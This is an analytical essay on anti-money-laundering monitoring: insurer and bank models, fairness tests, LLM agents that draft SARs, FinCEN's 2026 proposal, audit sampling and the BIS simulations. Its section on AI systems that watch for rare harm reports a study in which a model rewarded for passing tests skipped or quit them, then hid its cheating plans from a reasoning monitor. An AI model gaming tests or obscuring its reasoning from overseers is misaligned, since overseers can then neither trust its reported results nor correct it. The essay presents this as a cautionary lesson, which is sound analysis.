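Recall at 4% is the share of all laundering cases that fall within the 4% of claims with the highest scores. The insurer would not disclose how many claims it can check but considered 2 to 6% realistic.

| Target | Laundering cases captured | Average precision |
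|---|---:|---:|
| Laundering only | 53% | 1.4% |
| Four separate outcomes | 58% | 2.2% |
| Any investigated claim | 65% | 2.3% |
| Random order (capture only) | 4% | |

The broadest target worked best, probably because laundering and fraud look alike and 148 examples are few. Its advantage shrank as laundering cases accumulated. In the earliest test period, when the models had only 32 laundering cases to learn from, recall was 57% with the broad target and 46% with the laundering-only target. In the last period, with 119 cases to learn from, recall was between 66% and 68% with all three targets. Each test period contained only 29 laundering cases, so one case moves recall by more than three points.

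Low average precision means that most of the claims the model selects have nothing to do with laundering. In the last test period, selecting 4% of claims would have flagged about 6,900, including roughly 19 of the 29 laundering cases. Some of the others would have been fraud, which the insurer also wants to find. Fremtind currently settles 99.9% of claims without an investigation, so checks on 4% would presumably have to be quick.

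This is the best case here for machine learning. The model outperformed the insurer's existing rules at registration, though the company would not say by how much. Stopping a payment also has a direct effect, because the customer does not get the money whether or not anyone reads the SAR. A bank that trains a model to predict reports gets no such effect. But the insurer saves money on every claim it refuses, so it has its own reasons to be strict, and an honest customer may wait longer for a payment she is owed.

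The labels still depend on the insurer's judgement, and Goldar and colleagues describe three investigations that show how much the cases behind them vary. In one, a damaged sports car worth about $80,000 had an altered chassis number, and its electronics matched a vehicle reported stolen abroad. In another, a customer claimed about $90,000 for a burglary, but a locksmith concluded that someone had faked the damage to the door. The third customer claimed for a television worth about $2,000 that his company had bought. The shop confirmed the purchase, but he could not document that he had taken the set over from the company, so the insurer reported him. His case counts as much in training as the one involving the sports car.

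None of the 148 cases appears to have led to a prosecution for money laundering. The researchers searched Norway's database of court decisions in February 2026 and found no ruling in which a Fremtind customer had faced such a charge. They therefore have no court ruling that confirms any of the labels. The customers may still be guilty, because recent cases may not have reached court and the search would have missed any ruling that did not name the insurer.

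There is also a selection effect, because Fremtind opens a laundering investigation only when a fraud investigation gives it a reason to. A launderer's claim that looked honest would be among the 2.5 million ordinary claims, and the model would learn from it to treat similar people as low risk.

### Would the model treat a foreign customer differently?

Rules about risky countries affect many honest people. *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms* (Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of international students, who often have new accounts and send money across borders. Both are official warning signs, so a model may flag these students for behaviour that is normal for them.

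The researchers, from the Swiss institute IDSIA and the bank UBS, asked what a model would have done if the customer had come from another country. The model may respond to the country itself, which they call the direct effect and consider unfair. It may also respond to differences in how people in different countries use their accounts, which they call the indirect effect and consider potentially acceptable.

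Suppose a model flags 10 in 10,000 transactions when we set every sender's country to the United States. We then change the country to Spain but keep the customers' behaviour the same, and the model flags 11. When we also change the behaviour to what we would expect of Spanish customers, it flags 15. The direct effect is 1 extra flag per 10,000 transactions, the indirect effect is 4, and the total effect is 5, or 50% of the starting rate.

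Multerer and colleagues used about five million artificial transactions, of which 0.1% were laundering. The data set did not include countries, so they assigned countries from bank names and currencies, and they summarised each account's behaviour by how much and how often it paid. They tested three models with and without this extra information. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall, and 1 is the best possible score. The last column gives the range of direct effects across 21 countries, as a percentage of the model's rate for the United States.

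| Model | F1 without country and behaviour | F1 with both | Direct effect of country |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.15 | 0.19 | −53% to +43% |
| Simpler graph network | 0.20 | 0.42 | −79% to +590% |
| More advanced graph network | 0.56 | 0.58 | −14% to +46% |

A graph network is a model that also learns from the pattern of payments between accounts. The simpler graph network gained the most from the extra information and was the least fair. Its most extreme result, +590%, was for a country where the laundering rate in the artificial data happened to be 0.45% instead of about 0.1%. The model had apparently learned to treat the country itself as a warning sign.

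With the boosted trees, the total effect for the typical country was about +49%, and almost all of it came through behaviour. Someone who didn't separate the two effects might have concluded from the total that the model discriminated by country.

Multerer and colleagues interpret the results as a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, and this fits the simpler graph network well. But the most accurate model had some of the smallest country effects, so a bank may not have to choose between the two. A model that captures the payments better may rely less on the country.

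The test is of limited use to banks because its artificial data include a correct label for every transaction, whereas a bank has only its past reports. Suppose group A in the earlier example consists mostly of people who pay in cash. A model trained on the bank's labels would learn to treat cash as risky, without using anyone's nationality. If customers from one country use more cash than others, the test would classify the difference as an indirect effect, and the bank might accept it as legitimate. But the model would have learned to treat cash as risky because the bank checked cash customers four times as often.

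### Agents that investigate and write

Language models can now also do some of the analyst's work. An agent, a language model that can use tools and decide its own next step, might gather a customer's records, look for a pattern and draft the SAR. Researchers have measured parts of this work, but not whether the resulting reports help catch more criminals.

*Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) presents a system in which several agents share the task. One identifies the likely type of crime, others examine payments or search the news, another writes the draft and another checks it. A human investigator then edits the result. Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts on a scale from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency.

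The paper converts these ratings to 70% and 61%, and its conclusion describes the second as a time saving of around 61%. But nobody timed the investigators. Their rating of 3.06 is close to the middle of the scale, so they probably found the drafts moderately helpful. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of a SAR take between 25 and 315 minutes, so a simple timed comparison would be feasible.

The team had first tried giving the case data directly to older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. They handled simple cases well, but in complicated ones they invented transactions and conversations, even when instructed not to. Checking the drafts used up the time saved. Those models are several generations old, so this is little evidence of how often current ones make things up.

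The developers also scored drafts by comparing them with SARs that investigators had written. This is a sensible way to check whether a draft includes the dates, amounts and names. But a polished copy of a defensive report also scores highly, because the comparison does not measure whether the customer should have been reported.

Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *AMLBench*, used a more independent standard. They asked an agent based on GPT-6 Astra to trace the money in 24 real cryptocurrency cases, mostly thefts. The agent started with a few known transfers and could search the surrounding records for up to 50 rounds. The researchers compared its answer with annotations from earlier studies of the same cases, so the score did not depend on what any bank had reported.

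On average, 81% of the transfers the agent submitted belonged to the case (precision), and it found 60% of those it should have found (recall). In the three largest cases, recall was below 2%. In the Bybit exchange theft, for example, the agent submitted 2,085 transfers and 94% of them were correct, but the annotations listed almost 200,000. A supervisor who checked only the agent's answer would think it was excellent and not realise that 99% of the trail was missing.

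The agent may have done poorly on the large cases partly because it ran out of rounds, and more rounds could help. Recall also sometimes understates its work. In one case, 192 of the 193 relevant transfers that it saw and left out had moved no money. However, tracing the proceeds of a known theft is a different job from deciding whether a café owner's deposits are suspicious, and neither study measures performance on the second task.

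### Will cheaper drafting mean more reports?

In *More SARs, not better ones*, Butler expects agents to increase the number of SARs sharply over two to four years. A small team that now handles a few cases a week might handle dozens, and banks already prefer to file when in doubt. Butler quotes Jim Richards, a former head of AML at Wells Fargo, who expects "more SARs filed and not necessarily better" ones.

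A few banks could produce most of the increase. The largest institutions file more than 500 SARs a day, according to Butler, while the average community bank files fewer than one a week. The start of a surge might be hard to see because the usual statistics omit follow-up and corrected reports, which add about 20% to the total.

This is a forecast, as Butler has no data yet from banks that use agents. But it is consistent with Takáts's crying wolf model, where no fine would make the bank both monitor and report selectively once the cost of a report was halved.

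In the model, the forecast could be wrong if agents investigate better as well as write faster, because the bank can then be more confident that a customer is innocent and has less reason to report her just to be safe. Suppose the cost of a report halves and the precision of the bank's signal rises from 0.9 to 0.95. Fines between about 918 and 1,479 would then work, compared with 472 to 672 in the original example. Faster drafting is easier to sell and to measure than better investigation, which is a reason to worry that it will come first.

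Banks over-report partly because documenting a decision not to file takes work. Agents could also remove that reason by drafting the document. But a bank would still risk a fine only for failing to file a report.

### What goes wrong when firms buy the tools

The European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates bank supervision in the EU, keeps a database of serious AML failures that national authorities report. Over half of these failures involved improper use of compliance technology, according to the EBA's *A careless use of innovative compliance products can lead to money laundering* (2025). The formal opinion, EBA (2025), more cautiously attributes the failures to such misuse "at least in part". It cites a lack of in-house expertise, poor governance and weak oversight as causes.

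The finding covers all kinds of compliance software, so it can't be used to judge machine learning specifically. TD's Zelle rules, for example, were ordinary fixed thresholds that could hardly ever raise an alert, and they would presumably count as misuse too. The figure also doesn't show that technology makes failures more likely. Almost every bank uses some compliance software, so software would play a part in many failures even if it helped on the whole. To find out, the EBA would have to compare failure rates at similar firms that use different tools.

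The lack of expertise matters more for a trained model than for a fixed rule, because the model's faults are harder to see. Anyone who knows Zelle's limits can read a rule that requires $9,000 of Zelle payments in five days and see that it will almost never apply. A model that has learned to ignore consultants has no written rule that shows this. To notice it, the model's owner would have to know which customers the bank had reviewed in the past, and many firms that buy a model from a vendor may never think to ask.

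## How could the goal be specified better?

A bank reports a customer when a report costs it less than silence would. Suppose a report costs $1,000 to prepare. If the bank stays silent about a launderer, there is a 1% chance that the authorities find out and fine it $10 million, an expected loss of $100,000. For a customer with probability *p* of laundering money, the bank files when

p × $100,000 > $1,000,

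which means whenever *p* is above 1%.

Now suppose that each report also costs other people $5,000, in investigators' time and trouble for customers, and that catching a launderer is worth $60,000 to society. Society would want a report only when

p × $60,000 > $1,000 + $5,000,

or when *p* is above 10%. The fine does not appear here because it only moves money from the bank to the government. So the bank reports everyone between 1% and 10%, although society would be better off without those reports.

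A charge of $9,000 per report closes this gap. It raises the bank's cost of filing to $10,000, so filing is worthwhile for the bank only when the chance that the customer is laundering money is above 10%. The charge has to exceed the $5,000 of harm to others because, with the fine, a missed launderer costs the bank $100,000 but costs society $60,000.

Other combinations of fine and charge produce the same reports. Suppose analysts review 1,000 customers, of whom 100 have a 30% chance of being launderers, 600 a 2% chance and 300 a 0.5% chance.

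| Fine | Charge per report | Reports | Launderers reported | Net benefit to society | Expected cost to the bank |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| $10 million | none | 700 | 42 | −$1.68 million | $0.85 million |
| $10 million | $9,000 | 100 | 30 | $1.20 million | $2.35 million |
| $6 million | $5,000 | 100 | 30 | $1.20 million | $1.41 million |
| $1 million | none | 100 | 30 | $1.20 million | $0.24 million |

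The last three rows differ in how much incentive they give the bank to look for launderers. Finding and reporting one more launderer is worth $54,000 to society, after the cost of the report. With the $10 million fine and the $9,000 charge, doing so saves the bank $90,000, so the bank would spend too much on monitoring. With the $1 million fine, it saves the bank only $9,000, so the bank would spend too little. The bank's saving matches the $54,000 value to society only with the $6 million fine and the $5,000 charge, because each error then costs the bank what it costs society.

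The sum leaves a lot out. Nobody knows the true value of catching a launderer, and an analyst can only guess at *p*. The 1% chance of discovery depends on how hard the government investigates, and in Takáts's crying wolf model that depends on how informative the reports are. The sum also covers only customers whom the software has flagged, and it treats the bank as one decision-maker, although the officer who signs off a decision may fear for her own career. U.S. Bank's former risk officer had to pay $450,000 himself, and no charge on the bank's reports would have mattered much to him by comparison.

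The bank can also close the account. The $9,000 charge nearly triples the bank's expected cost for these 1,000 customers, so the bank would probably drop some of them. Takáts suggested returning the money to the industry as a whole, but that would not help these customers, because a bank would still avoid the charge by dropping them.

### Five remedies and how banks could game them

A fee per report is the simplest way to make false positives cost banks money, but the case for it is theoretical. The Italian and Dutch evidence suggests that banks change how much they report when the pressure on them changes, but not that they would respond well to a fee. A bank could cut its bill by putting 50 unrelated customers into one report, or by raising its alert thresholds so that it reviewed fewer customers. Charging only for reports that prove useless would be fairer, but someone would have to determine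 which reports were useless, and banks would have a reason to report mainly people the police had already asked about.

Feedback from investigators would let a bank correct its judgement. If investigators told the café owner's bank that its reports on cash deposits never helped, the bank could stop writing them. Investigators' ratings of reports would also make better training labels than the bank's past decisions. But the police have little feedback to pass on, since few of the agencies that GAO surveyed tracked their use of CTRs.

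Ratings are also easy to game. A subpoena reveals that the police are interested in a customer, so a report filed the following week may well earn a high rating while telling them little. Padding a report with names would make it turn up in more searches. Investigators could limit this by rating a random sample of each bank's reports by how much new information each one added. With a sample of 200 reports, 30% of them useful, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points. That is precise enough to tell a good bank from a bad one, but not to rank banks with similar results.

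Rewarding banks for the criminal payments they stop would bring the measure closer to the goal, and the Norwegian insurer's model is the closest evidence that this can work. But a bank rewarded for the total value it stopped could increase its reward by blocking more payments. If 5% of the money it blocks is criminal, a bank that blocks $20 million has stopped $1 million of criminal money and $19 million of legitimate money.

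The reward would therefore have to count only confirmed crime and subtract the harm to everyone else. This is feasible for scams, where a victim can confirm what happened. It is harder for laundering, where the customer may leave without explaining the payment and send the money through another bank. Asking about the payment helps a little, and the regulators' joint statement of September 2026 allows it.

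The usual measures leave out harm to excluded customers. A regulator could have banks count the accounts they close and the applications they refuse, by type of customer, and then review a random sample of the files. If it counted only closures, banks could refuse the same people when they applied, or ask for so many documents that applicants gave up. A penalty for exclusion would also protect launderers. In the earlier example, the bank saved $50 a year by closing an account, so a penalty worth more than that would keep the account open whether the customer was an honest shopkeeper or a launderer.

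American policy on access to banking is moving in two directions. The Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020 requires the Treasury to consider access to banking when it sets AML standards, and FinCEN encourages banks to judge customers case by case. But in November 2026 FinCEN proposed a rule on the information banks collect about the people who own their business customers. According to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026), the rule would confirm that banks may ask about immigration status and permission to work where other risk factors warrant it. It would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer identification number in place of a Social Security number for these owners. FinCEN presents both changes as safeguards against illicit finance. They may also make it harder for some lawful businesses to open an account, and a regulator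 would not know how many unless it counted refusals.

### Protecting the decision not to file

The last remedy is to protect a bank that looked at a customer, had good reason not to report her and turned out to be wrong. Suppose this protection cuts the chance of a fine from 1% to 0.1%. The expected loss then falls from $100,000 to $10,000, and the bank reports only customers who are more than 10% likely to be laundering money, even with no charge for filing. Unlike a smaller fine for everyone, this protection keeps the full fine for launderers the bank never looked at, so the bank still has a reason to look.

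The cost of documenting decisions not to file can undo much of this, as it does in the crying wolf model. If each write-up costs $500, the bank files when the probability of crime is above 5%, instead of 10%.

In October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators addressed this problem in guidance answering common questions about SARs. The guidance confirms that no rule requires a bank to document a decision not to file. If a bank chooses to do so, a short statement will usually be enough. The guidance also confirms that a cash transaction near $10,000 does not by itself require a SAR, and that a bank need not conduct a separate review after each report to check whether the activity has continued. Under this guidance, the café owner's bank might never have filed the second and third reports that led it to close her account. FinCEN (2026) describes the aim as avoiding work that gives the police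 nothing they need.

However, the guidance explains existing law and does not promise protection from a fine. A bank that keeps no note has little to show an examiner if the customer later turns out to be a launderer, so a cautious lawyer may still want a full note. In its April 2026 proposal, FinCEN also warned banks not to dismiss possible structuring as unimportant without checking for links to crimes such as drug trafficking. The warning is consistent with the guidance, but a cautious bank could take it as a reason to keep reporting. The latest annual count of SARs covers a year that ended nine days before the guidance appeared, so it cannot show any effect.

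If a written explanation for dismissing an alert protects a bank from fines, the bank has an incentive to produce explanations without investigating properly. An analyst could glance at an alert and paste in a standard explanation. Language models make this harder to spot because they can write a different, plausible explanation for every alert. A regulator could have someone reassess a random sample of dismissed alerts from the original records, without seeing the bank's explanations.

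### What FinCEN proposed in April 2026

The April proposal would change how regulators judge a bank's AML programme, meaning its policies, controls, staff and training. It replaces a 2024 draft that banks had criticised as an extra burden. The programme requirements would apply to eleven kinds of financial institution, from banks to casinos, but the new limits on enforcement would cover only banks.

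Regulators would apply separate tests to a programme's design and its operation. To pass the design test, a bank must assess its own laundering risks, direct more attention to higher-risk customers, arrange independent testing, train its staff and put a US-based officer in charge. It must also keep the design up to date. The design fails if the bank's own tests show that a new kind of customer is high-risk and the bank continues to treat those customers as low-risk. To pass the operation test, the bank must carry out the programme "in all material respects".

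A bank with a properly designed programme would face a penalty or other significant action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to operate it, not for isolated or technical faults. Banks could still face action for bad design, and criminal liability would not change. The banking regulators would generally have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking significant supervisory action on its behalf, and consider its comments.

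When deciding whether to act against a bank, or reviewing another regulator's plan to do so, FinCEN's director would consider whether the bank had given law enforcement "highly useful information" and whether it had used new methods, including artificial intelligence, with demonstrable results. Small banks with low-risk customers would not lose out merely because they had little to contribute.

This is a smaller move towards outcomes than it sounds. In 2020 FinCEN considered making useful information part of the definition of an effective programme. Under the 2026 draft, a programme is effective if the bank has designed it properly and operates it as designed. Usefulness is only a factor in the director's decision. A programme could therefore be legally effective even if its reports were useless.

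Even so, the draft would probably have caught the worst conduct described earlier. One of FinCEN's examples of failed operation is monitoring software that misses "material volumes or types of transactions", as TD Bank's did. Another is a bank ignoring serious warnings because it lacks the resources to act on them, which is close to what happened at U.S. Bank. FinCEN also states that it does not want "paper programs" that meet the requirements only in form.

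The weak point is the bank's own risk assessment. Examiners would check that a bank's spending followed from a reasonable assessment, but would not question reasonable conclusions about particular risks. A bank that wanted to save money could write an assessment to fit the monitoring it already had, much as TD did, and the examiner would have to show that the assessment was unreasonable.

Defensive filing might not change much either. The new limit applies to actions based on the programme rule, so the bank would feel safer about small faults in its procedures. But the limit seems to leave regulators free to pursue a bank for a SAR it should have filed, and in the opening calculation, the fine for that makes the bank report everyone above 1%.

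The credit for new technology could create another proxy, since a bank could adopt AI tools partly to impress the director and present their output as evidence of success. FinCEN also shares some of the banks' concern that the regulators' guidance on testing models is too burdensome for AML. If banks test their models less as a result, they will be less likely to notice a group of customers that a model has learned not to flag.

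### Would supervision become weaker?

The rule was still a proposal in late October 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. The Federal Reserve published a matching draft in July, after the other three banking regulators published theirs in April.

Transparency International U.S. (2026), an anti-corruption group, supports the aim but fears that the enforcement limit would protect a bank whose programme looks good on paper but fails in practice. It points out that a bank can reduce alerts by making its software less sensitive, cutting staff or ignoring high-risk customers, and still appear more efficient. It wants FinCEN to state that a fall in alerts or reports does not, by itself, show that a programme works. This is a sensible request, because a bank can produce the same fall by raising its alert threshold as by improving detection.

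The group also wants a clearer definition of a "significant or systemic" failure. A bank might monitor ordinary accounts well and its private banking clients badly. That failure would look small if measured by the number of accounts, but the private clients may include the corrupt officials who matter most. Under the group's wording, a serious failure in one high-risk part of the business would be enough for action.

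The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, makes a similar criticism of the undefined threshold (FDD 2026). It also doubts that FinCEN has enough staff for its larger role and suggests hiring more before the rule changes. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) has the opposite concern. It argues that testing whether a programme produces useful information is more subjective than applying a fixed rule, and so may give regulators more discretion to find fault afterwards. Both could be right, because a vague standard lets a lenient regulator excuse a serious failure and a strict regulator punish a minor one. A bank that cannot predict which it will face has a reason to keep filing defensively.

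CSBS, which represents state banking regulators, agrees with the proposal that supervisors should judge design and operation separately, but wants consultation with FinCEN to be optional. Hill and Davidson (2026), who chair the House financial services committee and one of its subcommittees, welcome the move away from "low-value reporting" and want banks to be free to use AI throughout their AML work.

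Recent penalties suggest that enforcement has continued. In August 2026 FinCEN imposed a $125 million penalty on UBS Financial Services, its largest against a securities broker under the Bank Secrecy Act. *Bank of America Hit With Historic $1.2 Billion Fine* (Meizlish, 2026) reports a much larger penalty in October. But these cases concern past conduct under the existing rules, so they are weak evidence of what regulators would do under the new ones.

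The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) and two regional bodies also criticised the United States in December 2026, concluding that it was falling short in its efforts against money laundering, according to Appel (2026), in *Weak US AML rules leave financial system vulnerable to criminals*. FATF (2026) assessed the country as it stood during a visit in March, a month before FinCEN published its draft proposal, so the conclusion does not apply to the proposal. But any weakening would start from a system that outside assessors already consider inadequate.

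### Lessons for AI systems that watch for rare harm

Other AI systems have much the same task as a bank's monitoring software. One might screen messages for planned attacks, and another might watch AI agents for attempts to sabotage their work. In all three settings, true cases are rare, most misses stay hidden, and operators can count alerts far more easily than they can measure the harm prevented.

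Before a detection system is built, the people commissioning it should write down what proxy they will measure, what they hope it indicates, and how the number could improve while the result got worse. For instance, if a company judges its sabotage monitor by the share of alerts that reviewers confirm, it can improve the score by raising the threshold until only blatant cases trigger an alert.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI model that was rewarded in training when its code passed a set of tests. The model learned to make the program quit before the tests ran, or to skip them, and still received the reward. TD's Zelle rules had a similar flaw, because an examiner who counted them would have concluded that TD had a control when it had hardly any.

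The researchers had a second model read the first model's written reasoning, which often included a plan to cheat. The second model caught 95% of these two kinds of cheating, compared with 60% when it saw only the actions. The researchers then penalised the first model in training whenever such a plan appeared in its reasoning. This helped at first, but after more training the model still cheated often, and the plans no longer appeared in its reasoning. A regulator who grades banks on their written explanations takes the same risk, because the explanations may improve without any change in the decisions.

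The comparison has limits. Training automatically adjusted the model towards whatever earned the reward, whereas managers at U.S. Bank knew what their alert caps were hiding and could have chosen otherwise. The researchers could also inspect the code and see that the model had cheated. A bank's regulator usually can't check so directly, so such gaming could last much longer in a bank than in a laboratory.

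Pricing both errors means giving them costs in the same unit. If a needless review costs *A* and a missed case costs *B*, the system should raise an alert when

pB > (1 − p)A, or p > A / (A + B).

If a review costs $20 and a missed case costs $200,000, the system should flag anything with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. A team judged only on reviewers' time would set the threshold far higher, and one judged only on missed cases would flag everything. The cost estimates will be rough, but writing them down lets other people challenge them. The calculation also needs accurate probabilities, which a model trained on a biased set of past alerts will not provide.

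The people who set the alert threshold should not also have to manage the resulting workload. U.S. Bank limited its alerts to match its staffing, and TD limited its monitoring to fit its budget. Under FinCEN's draft, the people who test a programme are separate from those who run it, but one officer is still responsible for both designing and operating it. A stricter arrangement would have one team set the threshold from the agreed costs and the estimated misses, and another manage the reviewers. If the reviewers could not keep up, their manager would have to ask for more staff or ask a senior executive to accept in writing a stated number of extra misses. The team that sets the threshold would be biased towards producing too many alerts, because it would not have to review them, so its performance should be judged on wasted reviews as well as missed cases.

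## How can an auditor tell whether a monitoring system serves its purpose?

An auditor can check a monitoring system in two ways. An audit of procedure tests whether the bank followed its rules, for instance whether analysts closed each alert on time and recorded why. An audit of purpose examines what the system missed and whom it harmed.

Suppose a bank's system caught 500 launderers this year and raised no alert on another million accounts. If the bank's analysts documented every decision and met every deadline, the bank would pass an audit of procedure whether the system missed 200 or 3,000 launderers among those million accounts.

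American banks must have their anti-money-laundering programmes tested independently, and most of this testing concerns procedure. According to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*, a chapter of the examiners' manual, the tester may review whether the bank's policies fit its risks, whether staff follow them, and whether the bank meets the rules on records and reports. These checks are useful because they can reveal problems such as long delays in reviewing alerts, but they don't count the suspicious activity that the system fails to flag.

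Banks' own measures have the same gap. The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, explains in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I* (2024) that banks judge their monitoring by the number of alerts, the share that become SARs and the warning signs covered. *The Wolfsberg Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part II* (2025) adds recall, the share of suspicious activity that monitoring catches. But it measures that share against "all known instances of suspicious activity", so a bank that knows of no misses would score 100%.

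### Looking where there was no alert

The most direct way to find cases the system missed is to thoroughly investigate a random sample of the accounts that raised no alert. If 1 in 1,000 of these accounts is a true case, the chance that *n* reviews find at least one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which reaches 95% at about 3,000 reviews. For other rates, the number of reviews needed for a 95% chance is roughly 3 divided by the rate.

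Suppose the bank reviews 3,000 of its million accounts and finds three launderers. Each reviewed account represents about 333 accounts, so the estimate is 1,000 missed launderers. The 95% range is wide, from about 200 to 2,900, because the review could easily have found one launderer or seven. The system caught 500, so its recall is probably between 15% and 71%.

That is a wide range, but the bank previously had no estimate. If each review takes two hours, the sample takes 6,000 hours, or a year's work for three to four people, which a large bank could afford.

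The bank can get more from the same effort by sampling more heavily where it expects more laundering. Suppose it gives every account a risk score and treats the 50,000 highest-scoring accounts as a separate group.

| | Higher-risk accounts | Lower-risk accounts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accounts without an alert | 50,000 | 950,000 |
| Accounts reviewed | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Launderers found | 18 | 0 |
| Accounts that each review stands for | 50 | 475 |
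| Estimated launderers missed | 900 | 0 |

The estimate is now 900 missed launderers, with a 95% range of about 530 to 2,570, so recall is between 16% and 48%. The upper limit on recall has dropped a lot because the estimate is based on 18 launderers found instead of three. The lower limit has hardly changed, because finding no launderers in 2,000 lower-risk accounts is still consistent with about 1,400 among all 950,000. To rule that out, the bank would have to review more lower-risk accounts. If it reviewed 10,000 and found one launderer, the range for recall would narrow to between 23% and 46%.

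If the risk scores are worthless, the uneven sample gives a somewhat less precise estimate than a simple random sample would, but the weights keep the estimate unbiased. The bank must include some of the lower-risk group, because otherwise it could not test whether the scores are right.

Reviewers' mistakes can change the estimate substantially. If they wrongly judge 1 in 1,000 innocent accounts to be laundering, 3,000 reviews produce about three false finds, as many as the true ones, and the estimate doubles. A second reviewer should therefore check every find. If reviewers overlook half of the launderers, the estimate halves. To measure how many they overlook, the auditor can add known laundering cases to the sample without telling them. If they recognise 80 out of 100 of these, dividing the estimate by 0.8 roughly corrects for the launderers they miss.

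The auditor should draw the sample from the bank's payment records rather than from its monitoring software. TD Bank's software left out 92% of transactions, so a sample from that software would have missed the largest gap in the system. Below-the-line testing is similarly limited because it covers only activity just under the threshold. The Wolfsberg Group reports that banks typically lower their thresholds by a small amount for these tests, such as 10%, and doubts that this finds much.

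### Who bears the false alarms?

The same records can show which customers the system flags without good reason. Suppose 4% of a bank's innocent customers from one country trigger an alert each year, against 1% of other innocent customers. The difference could be justified if the first group contains more launderers and the alerts catch them. But if random samples show the same rate of laundering in both groups, innocent customers in the first group are being flagged four times as often for no benefit.

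An auditor needs to sample closed accounts separately, because a sample of current accounts misses customers who have left. The closure files may show whether the bank had evidence about the person or only about that type of customer, but they do not show what happened to the person afterwards. A survey of former customers could measure how long they took to find another account. It should go to a random selection of everyone who left, so that receiving it does not suggest the bank filed a SAR on the recipient.

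### Planting cases

An auditor who plants invented laundering schemes in the data knows in advance what the software should flag. She could invent 100 schemes, run them through a copy of the bank's software and count how many raise an alert. If 60 do, the software's recall on schemes of this kind is about 60%, give or take 10 percentage points. Using a copy prevents the bank from reporting a fictional customer to the police.

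TD's rules for the payment service Zelle would have failed such a test. They would have raised no alert for a planted customer who sent $8,000, close to Zelle's monthly limit, in five days.

An auditor can also change one thing in the data at a time. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026) describes removing a laundering pattern from simulated data, or weakening a warning sign, to see how a system responds. If the system still raises an alert after the laundering pattern is removed, it was probably reacting to something else about the customer.

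### Aurora and Hertha

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has run two large tests with planted laundering. Both tested whether a wider view of payments helps detect it, since launderers spread money across banks and each bank sees only the payments that pass through it.

The BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* (2023) simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses, with 29 financial institutions in six countries. The researchers planted two kinds of scheme in the data, smurfing and a scheme in which money spread out through layers of accounts and then came together again. They compared fixed rules with four machine-learning models, and gave each method data from one institution, one country or all six countries.

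Fixed rules at a single institution caught at most 25% of the launderers. The best model, a graph network with data from all six countries, caught about 80%. Machine learning also reduced false positives, by about 40% within single institutions and about 75% with national data.

The team's choices favoured a wide view. The team chose complex schemes that it called "ideal for demonstrating the objectives of the project", and many of these crossed banks and borders. No scheme lasted longer than 14 days, no data were missing, and the launderers did not change their methods over time. The team wrote the fixed rules itself to imitate common practice, so the 25% is not a measurement of any real bank.

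In the second test, *Project Hertha* (2025), the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England used a larger simulation, covering 1.8 million accounts at eight invented banks and 308 million transactions over a year. The researchers planted 2,000 schemes of ten types. They trained models on seven of the types using the first nine months of data, then tested them on the last three months, with the other three types serving as new schemes.

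The banks' model could use everything the banks knew about their customers. The payment system's model had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and coded identifiers for the two accounts. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts with the highest scores.

| Illicit accounts found | Banks alone | Payment system alone | Together |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Types of scheme in the training data | 52% | 48% | 57% |
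| New types of scheme | 33% | 31% | 41% |
| All types | 44% | 39% | 49% |

In Hertha, sharing raised the detection rate from 44% to 49%, a much smaller gain than in Aurora. One reason is that Aurora's headline comparison both replaced rules with machine learning and expanded from one institution to six countries. Hertha's banks already had machine learning when working alone, so its result is the better guide to what sharing adds. Hertha's simulation also left out business accounts and cross-border payment systems.

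Yield is a poor guide to recall, as the payment system's results show. When the model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of its flags were correct. At a much looser setting, it found 51% of the illicit accounts, but only 27% of its flags were correct. An auditor who saw only the yield would prefer the first setting.

Models that looked for unusual behaviour without past examples found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% for the payment system's trained model. The trained model learned from labels that were correct because the researchers had planted the crimes. A real bank would have to train on its past reports instead, so its model would probably do worse.

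### How far can a simulation be trusted?

A high score may only mean that the planted cases were easy. In Hertha, average precision (precision averaged over different levels of recall) ranged from about 1% on the hardest type of scheme to about 90% on the easiest. The team could have reported almost any overall score with a different mix of the same ten types.

Chen, Li and colleagues (*TransXion*, 2026) tested XGBoost, a popular program for gradient-boosted trees, on several public simulations. Its average precision was 0.92 on AMLSim, 0.38 on AMLWorld and 0.17 on their own simulation, TransXion. The data sets contain different proportions of laundering, which affects the score, but a vendor could still look excellent or poor depending on which simulation it chose.

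They attribute much of the difference to templates. Older simulations plant copies of a few standard patterns, and a detector can learn to recognise the template. To test this, they kept AMLWorld's payment network and changed only the planted schemes, using a program that adjusted them to evade a detector. The average precision of one graph network fell from 0.64 to 0.51. When the program adjusted the schemes to evade a different kind of detector, the score fell to 0.43. Real launderers also adapt, so a test with fixed schemes probably overstates how well a system will do against them.

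Some developers test a detection system on data they generated themselves. *AMLNet* (2025) reports a recall of 97% and a precision of 84% for a detection system, on about 1.1 million transactions from the same project's simulator. The paper defends this approach as established practice in the field. The result shows that the system can find what its developers planted, but it is weak evidence that the system would perform as well at a bank.

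The choice of score also affects how good a system looks. On TransXion, the same graph network had a nearly perfect AUC of 0.97 but an average precision of only 0.29. When laundering is rare, a model can rank most legitimate payments correctly and still raise many false alarms for each case of laundering it catches. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026), which assumes that about 1 in 1,000 transactions is laundering, therefore recommends more practical measures, such as the recall a system achieves when 90% of its alerts are correct.

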